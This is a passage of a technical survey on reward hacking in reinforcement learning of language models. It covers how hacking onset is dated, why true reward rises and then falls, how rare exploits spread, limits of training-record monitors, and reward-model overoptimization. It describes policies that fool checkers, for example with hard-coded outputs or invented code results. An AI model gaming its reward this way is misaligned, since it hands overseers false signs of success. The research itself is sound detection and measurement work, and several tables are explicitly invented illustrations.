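Changes in the mix of prompts also move the curve. Deng and colleagues compute the hack rate from each training batch, and some of their runs order the prompts by how often the original model hacked them. In such a run, the measured rate would change from batch to batch even if the policy were frozen. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts removes this effect.

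### Flat peaks and sparse checkpoints

The turning point is harder to locate than a threshold crossing, because a curve is nearly level around its peak. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. The test had 1,000 prompts, so if each answer either passed or failed, the standard error of one checkpoint's score would be about 1.5 points, half of the decline. A checkpoint 40 steps to either side of the peak might be just as good. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak near step 200. That decline is not in doubt, but its starting point may still be uncertain by a few checkpoints.

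Picking the highest point of a noisy curve also overestimates the peak. Verma chose an agent's checkpoint from step 750 using about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint answered 66.7% of one trivia set correctly in that small sample, but only 55.6% on 500 questions. With 36 questions and accuracy near one half, the 95% margin of error is about ±16 points. A later decline measured from such a peak would partly be regression to the mean, so the peak checkpoint needs a second test on fresh questions.

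Both tests must also use the same method. Verma twice evaluated a single checkpoint on 500 questions per dataset and got overall accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Possible reasons include differences in the question files, tool descriptions and rules for extracting answers. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in the case that opened this section, so changing the evaluation script mid-run could create a false turning point or hide a real one.

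A fall counts as a turning point only if it lasts, which a short record may not show. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports three runs with a reward based on word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. In one run, held-out accuracy collapsed between steps 130 and 190. Another run, with the same reward but a different random seed, reached its best accuracy at step 310, its last evaluation. Anyone who stopped the first run at step 190 could easily have mistaken a deep dip for the end of useful training.

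Smoothing cannot recover what happened between checkpoints. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested its policies on 2,000 held-out instructions, which keeps sampling error small, but did so only every 300 steps. On that schedule, the three earliest onsets in Wang and colleagues' six hacked runs would have first appeared at step 300 and the other three at step 600. If a criterion is unmet at one checkpoint and met at the next, the onset can only be dated to the interval between them.

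### An invented run

The following invented numbers describe one run with an evaluation every 20 steps. Both averages cover three checkpoints, except that the centered one covers only two at each end of the run.

| Step | Hack rate | Centered average | Trailing average | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | – | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | 0.35 |
| 60 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
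| 80 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 120 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 140 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 160 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 180 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 220 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 240 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The hacking onset depends on both the threshold and the treatment of noise:

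| Rule | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First raw value at the threshold | 100 | 100 | 240 |
| First of two consecutive raw values | 140 | 180 | None by 240 |
| Centered average of three | 100 | 180 | 240 |
| Centered average of five | 120 | 180 | None by 240 |
| Trailing average of three | 120 | 200 | None by 240 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the isolated value of 0.27 at step 100 leads one rule to place the onset 80 steps earlier than any other rule does. If the standard error is 0.06, a true rate of 0.16 could easily have produced that value. The trailing average places the onset one checkpoint later than the centered average of the same length, as the lag formula predicts. With a threshold of 0.50, the rules disagree about whether the run has an onset, and the two that find one rely on the final checkpoint, so there is no later checkpoint to confirm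 the rise.

True reward is highest at step 120, but its centered averages over three and five checkpoints both peak at step 140. Five of the six checkpoints from step 80 to step 180 are within 0.02 of the maximum. If the standard error is 0.02, we can conclude only that true reward leveled off around step 80 and was clearly falling by step 220.

### Repeated runs and runs without an onset

A single run shows only one of a range of possible onsets. Runs with identical settings differ because each samples different rollouts, and a hack found early by chance can change the rest of the run. Deng and colleagues used ten random seeds for each combination of settings in their main test. Wang and colleagues did one run per setting, so some of the differences in their table could be due to chance.

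Verma gives a standard formula for the number of seeds needed to compare two settings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Verma applies it to accuracy, but it works for onsets too, as long as they are roughly normally distributed and every run has one. If onsets vary by 50 steps from seed to seed, detecting a 50-step difference takes 16 runs per setting, and a 25-step difference takes 63. Resampling the available runs is no way around this. As *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) points out, there are only ten different ways to resample three seeds with replacement, if order doesn't matter.

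Many runs end without an onset. Dropping them removes the slowest runs and makes the average onset too early, as *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026), a simulation study from another field, notes about its own threshold crossings. Recording the last training step, T, as the onset for these runs, as Deng and colleagues do, also underestimates the true average onset and makes the estimate depend on how long the experiment lasted.

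In a hypothetical set of five 300-step runs, three have onsets at steps 120, 150 and 180, and two never reach the threshold. Dropping those two gives a mean onset of 150, while entering 300 for them gives 210. If training had lasted 600 steps and they still hadn't reached the threshold, entering 600 would give a mean of 330. The median is 180 with either 300 or 600, because it depends only on those two runs having later onsets than the other three.

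That is a good reason to report medians, as Deng and colleagues do. But when half or more of the runs have no onset, the median can reflect T instead of an actual onset. On one of their eight test recipes, both their simulator and the real runs they used for comparison had an error of exactly zero, which would happen if every run had been entered at T. In that case, the exact match would not be evidence that the simulator can predict an onset.

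The mean is still usable if reported as a restricted mean, the average number of steps before onset within the first T steps. If no run in a setting has an onset, the restricted mean equals T, so a ratio between two settings may compare an observed time with the length of the experiment.

Runs that stop at different times need a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical statistics that estimates the share of runs still without an onset at each step. The curve starts at 1. Whenever runs reach onset, one multiplies the current value by

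1 − (runs reaching onset now) / (runs still under observation just before).

A run that stops before its onset counts as under observation until it stops, and its removal does not lower the survival curve, which estimates the fraction of runs without an onset. Suppose three of five runs have onsets at steps 120, 180 and 240, one crashes at step 150, and one finishes at step 300 with no onset. The curve falls to 4/5 at step 120. Three runs remain after the crash, so the curve falls to 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53 at step 180 and to 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 at step 240. The estimated median onset is step 240, where the curve first drops below one half. Treating the crash as an onset would have given a median of 180.

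The method assumes that when a run ends is unrelated to its risk of hacking. If researchers stop runs because the outputs have started to look strange, the curve will overestimate the share of runs without onset. The method also cannot distinguish a late onset from one that would never come. If the curve levels off at 0.4, an estimated 40% of runs had no onset in the time observed, but the data cannot show whether they would have had one later.

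Averaging the hack-rate curves of several runs before looking for an onset can also mislead. If each run jumps from no hacking to constant hacking at a different step, the average curve rises smoothly, as if hacking had developed gradually. Finding the onset in each run separately avoids this problem.

### Steps, rollouts and KL divergence

Training steps are convenient for measuring onset within one run, but they are a poor unit for comparing setups because the number of rollouts per step varies. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, it ranged from 128 to 1,024. Suppose one setup uses 256 rollouts per step and reaches onset at step 100, after 25,600 rollouts. Another uses 1,024 per step and reaches onset at step 50, after 51,200 rollouts. The second hacks sooner in steps but later in rollouts. Rollouts are the better unit for measuring how many samples it takes to find an exploit, or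 how much a developer can generate before hacking begins. Developers still need the onset in steps to schedule checkpoints.

Neither unit measures how much the policy has changed. A step can change it much more at a high learning rate than at a low one, and the change per step also varies within a run. In the legal run of Sahoo and Shenk, KL divergence from the starting model rose by about 0.001 between steps 15 and 30 and by about 0.005 between steps 30 and 45. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50%, 44% and 33% at those three checkpoints. The first drop amounts to five questions and could be chance.

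Plotting true reward against KL divergence from the initial policy makes it easier to compare runs with different learning rates. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) uses such a plot to study proxies that score the best responses incorrectly. Performance looks acceptable at small KL divergence and collapses as the divergence grows. The plot may also show that a run with no hacking after 1,000 steps has barely moved from the initial policy.

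KL divergence has drawbacks as a measure of training progress. It is estimated from sampled responses, and its size depends on whether one adds up the differences over a whole response or averages them per word. It can fall during training, so several checkpoints may have the same value. Two policies can also diverge equally from the starting model in different ways, with only one of them hacking. It is best to report KL divergence at the onset alongside the step and rollout counts.

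### Reporting checklist

- Name the criterion, its threshold and the rules for labeling a rollout as a hack.
- Give the smoothing method and window, and state whether the window is centered or trailing.
- State how many evaluations in a row must meet the criterion, and which one supplies the date.
- Report the checkpoint spacing, and give the onset as an interval between checkpoints.
- Give the number of prompts and the rollouts per prompt, with a standard error that allows for clustering.
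- Show how the date moves under other reasonable thresholds and windows.
- For a turning point, list all checkpoints that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one.
- Report every seed, including runs without an onset and the step at which each of them ended.
- Convert the onset into rollouts, and give the KL divergence at that point.
- Publish the unsmoothed values, so that others can apply a different criterion.

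## Why true reward can rise first and fall later

A checker that returns only pass or fail pays the same for a hack as for a correct answer. Proxy reward is then the share of answers that pass, and it can keep climbing while hacks replace correct answers. Moya and colleagues track the two parts separately. Let p be the share of responses the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, then

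- proxy reward = p
- hack rate = pq
- true reward = p(1 − q).

### Gains from acceptance, losses from hacks

Write p′ and q′ for the rates at which p and q grow. True reward changes at the rate (1 − q)p′ − pq′, so it falls when

pq′ > (1 − q)p′.

The left side is the loss from a growing share of hacks, and the right side is the gain from rising acceptance. An invented run shows how the balance can tip:

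| Checkpoint | p | q | Hack rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.630 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.360 | 0.440 |

The hack rate nearly triples between the first two checkpoints, but true reward still improves because rising acceptance adds 0.185 and the larger share of hacks subtracts only 0.03. Between the second and third checkpoints, acceptance adds about 0.07 and hacks subtract 0.26, so true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising.

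Moya and colleagues analyze an idealized policy that follows the exact gradient of proxy reward in infinitely small steps. Its proxy reward never falls, and its true reward can fall only while proxy reward is still rising. They prove that a run contains two checkpoints between which proxy and true reward move in opposite directions if and only if the inequality above holds at some moment. The inequality may hold only briefly, so the fall in true reward may not last.

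The analysis also assumes a fixed checker and a fixed mix of prompts. Adding tests halfway through a run changes p and q even if the policy stays the same. If the checker rejects some correct answers, true reward can fall because training removes those answers, which is a different problem from hacking. The decomposition needs a yes-or-no reward, so it suits automatic tests better than learned reward models with continuous scores.

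### What makes the share of hacks grow

Since the reward does not favor hacks over correct answers, any preference for them comes from how the model's weights connect different kinds of answers. For any group of responses, some direction of change in the weights raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these directions, with their lengths, s_G for correct answers, s_H for hacks and s_N for rejected answers. Moya and colleagues show that the log-odds of a hack among accepted answers, log(q/(1 − q)), grow at the rate

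p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The share of hacks rises whenever the bracket is positive.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones favors hacks even more. For example, a coding policy might learn to print results in exactly the format the tests expect, which helps correct programs but could help programs with hard-coded outputs more. Leakage is negative if learning to do the task properly draws probability away from hacks. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with q, because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers.

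These terms create a feedback loop, since more hacks mean more hack bias, which favors still more hacks. Negative leakage can hold the loop back up to a threshold,

q* = −leakage / ‖s_H − s_G‖².

The share of hacks shrinks below the threshold q* and grows above it. The threshold moves as the weights change, so a run that starts below it may later cross it.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a contextual bandit, a toy problem in which the policy picks one response per prompt and gets its reward immediately. Each of the eight prompts had 48 possible responses, split equally among correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The policy started with two thirds of its probability on accepted responses. With leakage at −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² at 4, the starting threshold was q* = 0.25. When hacks started at 10% of accepted responses, correctness rose throughout. When they started at 30%, it rose and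 then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

They also kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Leakage moved to +1 in one variant, where correctness peaked almost immediately, and to −3 in another, where correctness rose throughout. Two runs with the same acceptance rate and share of hacks can therefore end differently because of their rejected responses, even though those responses receive no reward.

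### Why the fall tends to come late

Combining the formulas of Moya and colleagues gives a condition that they do not state. Their equations imply that p grows at the rate (1 − p)²‖s_N‖². Writing B for the bracket above and substituting both growth rates into the first inequality, true reward falls when

p²qB > (1 − p)‖s_N‖².

Early in training, p and q are usually small, so the left side is small. The right side shrinks toward zero as rejected answers run out. If B stays positive and the other quantities stay reasonable in size, true reward must start to fall before acceptance reaches 100%.

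The starting values of the five bandit runs agree with this condition:

| Starting q | Leakage | Hack bias | Left side | Right side | Correctness in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.03 | 0.16 | Rose |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.15 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.19 | Fell |
| 0.3 | +1 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 0.3 | −3 | 1.2 | −0.24 | 0.27 | Rose |

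In the three runs where true reward fell, the left side began either larger than the right side or smaller but positive. The left side was negative in the two runs where true reward never fell.

There is less evidence from language models that true reward rises first. Moya and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. However, the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks, so correctness had little chance to rise first. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a run in which true reward had a clear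 peak, at 0.505. It was 0.19 after one pass through the training prompts and zero after two. Proxy reward leveled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps.

### How long a rare exploit stays rare

Given the threshold q*, it is unclear how exploits that start out rare can spread. In the simplest case Moya and colleagues work through, a policy has one correct, one hacked and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable weight. Hacks then gain share only if they are already more common than correct answers.

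A rare exploit can still spread if honest attempts often fail and the policy cannot tell in advance which ones will. Then s_G and s_N are equal, because any change that makes successful attempts more likely makes failed ones more likely by the same proportion. Leakage is zero and hack bias is positive, so the exploit grows from any starting point, but slowly, because hack bias is proportional to q.

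How slowly the exploit becomes more common depends on the update rule. The estimates below come from a new calculation, not a published result. They assume a policy with one adjustable number, the log-odds of using the exploit. The exploit always earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the exploit's probability, p, is also the expected reward. The initial value of p is p₀.

Under plain policy gradient, the log-odds rise at the rate p(1 − p). A small change in log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

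p′ = p²(1 − p)².

Integrating from p₀ to one half gives a delay of 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 log((1 − p₀)/p₀). For a rare exploit this is roughly 1/p₀.

GRPO in its original form divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here is √(p(1 − p)). A rare exploit makes this number small, so the division enlarges the update. The growth rate becomes (p(1 − p))^(3/2), the same law that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive for correct answers under a perfect checker. Their solution gives a time to 50% of

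2(1 − 2p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)),

or about 2/√p₀ for a rare exploit.

Update rules that multiply each response's probability by a factor based on its reward instead raise the log-odds at a constant rate, so the delay is only log((1 − p₀)/p₀).

| Starting probability | Plain policy gradient | GRPO-style normalization | Constant rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 108 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 | 63 | 6.9 |
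| 1 in 10,000 | 10,017 | 200 | 9.2 |

The units depend on the learning rate, so values can be compared only within a column. Making an exploit ten times rarer multiplies the delay by nearly ten in the first column and by about three in the second, and adds a fixed 2.3 in the third.

The exploit's probability also grows very unevenly. With normalization and a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, it stays below 1% for 69% of the delay and rises from 10% to 50% in only the last 8%. A plot of the hack rate would look flat for a long time and then appear to change suddenly, although the same rule operates throughout.

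During that flat stretch, common useful behaviors spread and raise true reward before the rare exploit spreads. Under the same normalized rule, if the policy already uses a correct method 30% of the time on prompts where no other behavior earns reward, that method would reach 50% use about 36 times sooner than the exploit.

Honest success also slows the exploit's growth. Suppose honest attempts succeed with a fixed probability a. Under plain policy gradient, the exploit's advantage shrinks, so the delay grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a). Under normalization, the standard deviation no longer approaches zero when the exploit is rare, because honest rewards vary too. The delay then grows as 1/p₀ again, so the square-root formula applies only when almost nothing except the exploit earns reward.

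A likelier but lower-scoring answer can further delay the spread of the top-scoring one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for plain policy gradient on a single prompt. Without a competitor, a rare top-scoring answer with initial probability p₀ takes over in a time of order 1/p₀ at most. With a much likelier mediocre answer, the top-scoring answer becomes rarer before it spreads, and the time grows at least as fast as p₀^(−14/13). If the top-scoring answer is a hack and the mediocre one is an honest partial solution, a falling hack rate early in a run may not indicate safety.

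None of these formulas can predict how many steps the delay will last in a real run. They use exact gradients, but real training cannot reinforce an exploit until a rollout contains it. The optimizer also changes the delay. Adam, for example, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the one-parameter policy, this would keep steps large even when the gradient is tiny, bringing the delay closer to the logarithmic formula. In a language model, the same weights affect many behaviors, so Adam's effect on the delay for any one exploit is hard to predict.

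### Errors that don't end in a fall

Many checkers make mistakes without ruining training. Rad and colleagues explain one such case, in which errors are random. Their checker accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, whatever it contains, and likewise rejects correct answers at a fixed rate. The outcome then depends on

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

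If J is positive, accuracy rises toward the same final level as with a perfect checker, but more slowly, taking roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. If J is negative, accuracy falls. In an experiment that added random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, the direction of learning did switch near J = 0.

In Rad and colleagues' model, true reward can't rise and then fall as long as the error rates stay fixed. In the bandit runs above, J was always positive because the checker accepted every correct answer and rejected some wrong ones, but correctness still fell. The results differ because Rad and colleagues' model, unlike the bandit, treats all wrong answers as interchangeable. A policy that can move from rejected wrong answers to accepted ones will raise the checker's error rate as it learns, and a value of J measured before training doesn't reflect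 that increase.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect in language models learning to add and subtract decimals. With an exact checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then made the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it in front of normal working, and accuracy plateaued at a lower level. When the word was "python", the model began writing code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

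To explain such differences, they measured a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, computed with the exact checker, of answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than others to the same question. Triggers with a positive value led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, and the rare ones spread along with correct answers. Among triggers with a negative value, common ones led to collapse and rare ones mostly died out. This measure is related to leakage, because both depend on whether learning the task also promotes the behavior that the checker wrongly rewards.

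A plateau also fits the p and q account. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right number, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so no rollout had much of an advantage, and learning stalled before it could do further damage. Egashira and colleagues then allowed errors on only one side of the right number, which halved the accepted range. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but results got worse, probably because the policy learned to over- or underestimate.

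Naturally occurring faults may be milder than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that training on naturally incomplete test suites did not make wrongly accepted programs more common in any of three model families, and made them slightly rarer in one. The study attributes this to a positive J, but that can't be a sufficient explanation because J was also positive at the start of the "python" run. Another possible explanation is that the gaps in ordinary tests let through assorted bugs with no common pattern for a policy to learn.

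Some errors in the proxy reward even help true reward rise. Shang and colleagues show that a reward which correctly gives partial credit to a mediocre answer can trap the policy there, if that answer starts out much likelier than the best one. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a low score removes the trap, and true reward then rises faster than it would if the policy were trained on the true reward. In a related experiment, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could leave the model satisfying only the easy one, while giving credit only for satisfying both let it learn both. For some pairs of constraints, however, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing credit failed.

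They also classify errors on very improbable answers as benign, because such answers barely affect the updates. But their guarantee covers only a chosen length of training, and the maximum probability it allows shrinks exponentially with that length. An error that is harmless for the first 200 steps can therefore lead to a dominant hack by step 1,000.

### What the training record cannot reveal

In the invented run at the start of this section, p is 0.50, then 0.70, then 0.80. An observer who sees only p cannot tell whether 45% of accepted answers are hacks by the end of the run, or whether there are no hacks and true reward equals p throughout.

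The full training record does not resolve this ambiguity, as the two-worlds proof by Moya and colleagues showed in the first section. If both worlds use the same random draws, the first update is the same in both, so the second step starts from identical policies, and the argument repeats for every later step. Over all random draws, the two records therefore have the same distribution, so any alarm based on the record alone must go off as often in the world without hacks as in the world with them.

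Even if we know that some accepted answers are hacks, the record doesn't show which ones. Reversing every label in any labeling of the accepted answers as correct or hacked leaves the record unchanged, so a guess about a particular answer is right under only one of the two labelings. A monitor that labels answers from the record must therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

The same reversal limits attempts to steer training, because an update that makes hacks rarer under one labeling makes correct answers rarer under the other. A rule that uses only the record therefore can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. In the bandit, Moya and colleagues tried penalizing the size of the reward gradient. At its strongest setting, the penalty reached both goals, fewer hacks and no loss of correct answers, less than a quarter of the time under one labeling and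 never under the reversed one.

A KL penalty has the same limitation, since it restricts how far the policy moves without regard to direction. Moya and colleagues' bounds imply that a policy starting at the reference model, with acceptance p(0) and penalty weight β, can change its hack rate by at most

√((1 − p(0)) / (2β)).

With p(0) = 0.5, the limit is 0.22 when β = 5 and 2.5 when β = 0.04. The second limit has no effect because the quantity it bounds is always between 0 and 1.

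These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every labeling consistent with the checker, but a real monitor usually knows enough to rule out most of those labelings. In the coding run of Beigi and colleagues, the training record contained the full text of the programs that returned an object equal to anything, and any programmer could recognize them as hacks. Moya and colleagues use human or automatic audits of accepted answers to correct the training.

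Monitors that look for unusual patterns also rely on outside knowledge, because they assume what hacking looks like. A sudden change in style may mean that the policy has found an exploit or a better method. An alarm is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that such changes usually come from exploits in that setting.

### Can true reward peak more than once?

The rise and fall of true reward is easier to explain for best-of-n sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy reward out of n, than for training. We can rank all of a model's responses by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and write r(u) for the average true reward at rank u. The selected response has rank u or less with probability uⁿ, so increasing n steadily shifts the selection toward the top ranks.

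Suppose true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.95, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward of the winner is 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. It rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to a maximum of 0.75 at n = 4, then drops to 0.44 at n = 16 and 0.04 at n = 64. When n is small, the faulty top 5% of responses hardly matter because they seldom win.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It either moves one way throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state this for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold in every such case. If true reward is 1 for ranks from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.9 to 0.99, and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.59 at n = 1, 0.37 at n = 3, 0.71 at n = 25 and 0.13 at n = 200, so it changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a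 result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

The conclusion does hold if r(u) changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises. For a smooth r, the slope of average true reward with respect to n is

∫ r′(u) × (−log u) × uⁿ du.

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of r, and the weights shift toward higher ranks as n increases. If r rises up to some rank and falls beyond it, the sum can change sign at most once, from positive to negative. A proxy that is reliable except among its highest-scoring responses meets this condition, but a proxy with several separate flaws may not.

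The policy that exactly maximizes proxy reward minus β times KL divergence behaves similarly. It multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward, so lowering β shifts probability toward the responses with the highest proxy reward, much as raising n does. For a single prompt, true reward changes direction at most once as β falls, under the same condition on r. In a real run, true reward can dip, recover and fall again, because gradient training with a fixed β does not pass through these optimal policies in order and progresses at different speeds on different prompts.

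## Overoptimizing learned reward models

By 2022, researchers had collected many examples of reward hacking but had rarely measured how it depends on the amount of optimization. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured this for nine pairs of proxy and true rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained small neural networks, not language models, using hand-written formulas as proxies instead of learned reward models.

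They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy. In five of the nine pairs, larger networks ended up with less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt. One of the abrupt cases involved cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward favored short commutes, while the proxy favored high average speed. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This kept the highway traffic moving and raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

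These thresholds are network sizes, not training steps. Pan and colleagues varied training time in only one environment, the Atari game, using a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, but further training then raised proxy reward and lowered true reward. When they varied network size, what appears to be the same proxy caused no such fall, so a proxy that is safe for larger models may still fail with longer training.

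They also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, once very early in training and once at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but usually still high, even for some pairs in which true reward had fallen. A high correlation does not rule out hacking, because it is measured across episodes from a single policy, and hacking is a change from one policy to the next.

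### Two fitted curves

Measuring true reward for a language model is expensive if people have to judge the responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a policy against each small model and used the large one as the "gold" evaluator, which measured true reward. Some experiments optimized with best-of-n sampling, and others with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older RL algorithm than GRPO.

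They plotted the gain in gold score, R, against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- RL: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and between reward models. A larger a makes the early gain steeper, and a larger b makes the proxy's errors cancel that gain sooner.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For RL, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and the gain there is b times that d. The following values use invented constants:

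| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| d at the peak | 2 | 2.72 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 7.4 |
| Gain at the peak | 1 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence where the whole gain is lost | 16 | 54.6 |

For best-of-n, KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a value of 4 corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses.

The RL peak can also be converted into a training step. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the step count, so d grew roughly in proportion to the step count. If d reaches 1 at step 100 in the example, true reward peaks at step 272 and falls back to its starting value by step 739. True reward changes little near the peak, staying within 5% of the peak gain from about step 190 to step 362. Proxy reward keeps rising throughout, eventually in rough proportion to d.

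The exponential makes the turning point sensitive to small errors in the constants. The turning point would be at step 227 if the true b were 10% higher than 0.5, and at step 340 if it were 10% lower. A fit that looks excellent on a plot can still give a poor forecast of when to stop.

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the RL one. Gao and colleagues chose it from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. They also tested how well the RL formula extrapolates from small distances to larger ones, but they had chosen that formula after seeing all the data.

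They warn that the RL formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. This matters for studying delay because the formula predicts that true reward rises first for any positive b. It can describe a delay that has occurred, but fitting it to a run is not evidence that true reward had to rise at the start.

### What moved the peak

True reward began to fall later when the reward model was larger. In the RL runs, the same value of a fit every reward-model size, while b decreased smoothly as reward models grew. In the example above, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the turning point from step 272 to step 448 and raise the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

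More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect on a and b. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not.

In a comparison of only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

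The KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the size of the penalty, while proxy reward was higher with a penalty than without one. A strong penalty made KL divergence level off, which limited overoptimization in the same way as early stopping. This could delay the point where the gold score starts to fall, or keep a run from reaching it. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

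Random noise in the reward model cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score, the expected gain in true reward is then the gain in proxy score multiplied by

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of any proxy gain is real. This fraction is never negative, so more optimization would always help a little. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are far too long.

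*Chasing the Tail* argues from theory that a proxy's errors do the most harm among the highest-scoring responses. A proxy that ranks the best 10% of responses correctly and misgrades the rest still gives nearly the best possible result at moderate KL divergence. Reversing the order within the best 10% does limited harm in this model, because even unlimited optimization ends with a response better than 90% of the original policy's. True reward can fall below its starting value only if the proxy gives top scores to responses that are worse than average.

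### Confirmations and revisions

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same early improvement in true performance, often followed by a fall.

The shape of the curve is less certain. Direct alignment methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train a policy on recorded preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to results from such policies, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well. If both curves peak at the same d, the whole gain disappears at twice that distance under the best-of-n formula and at 2.7 times that distance under the RL formula.

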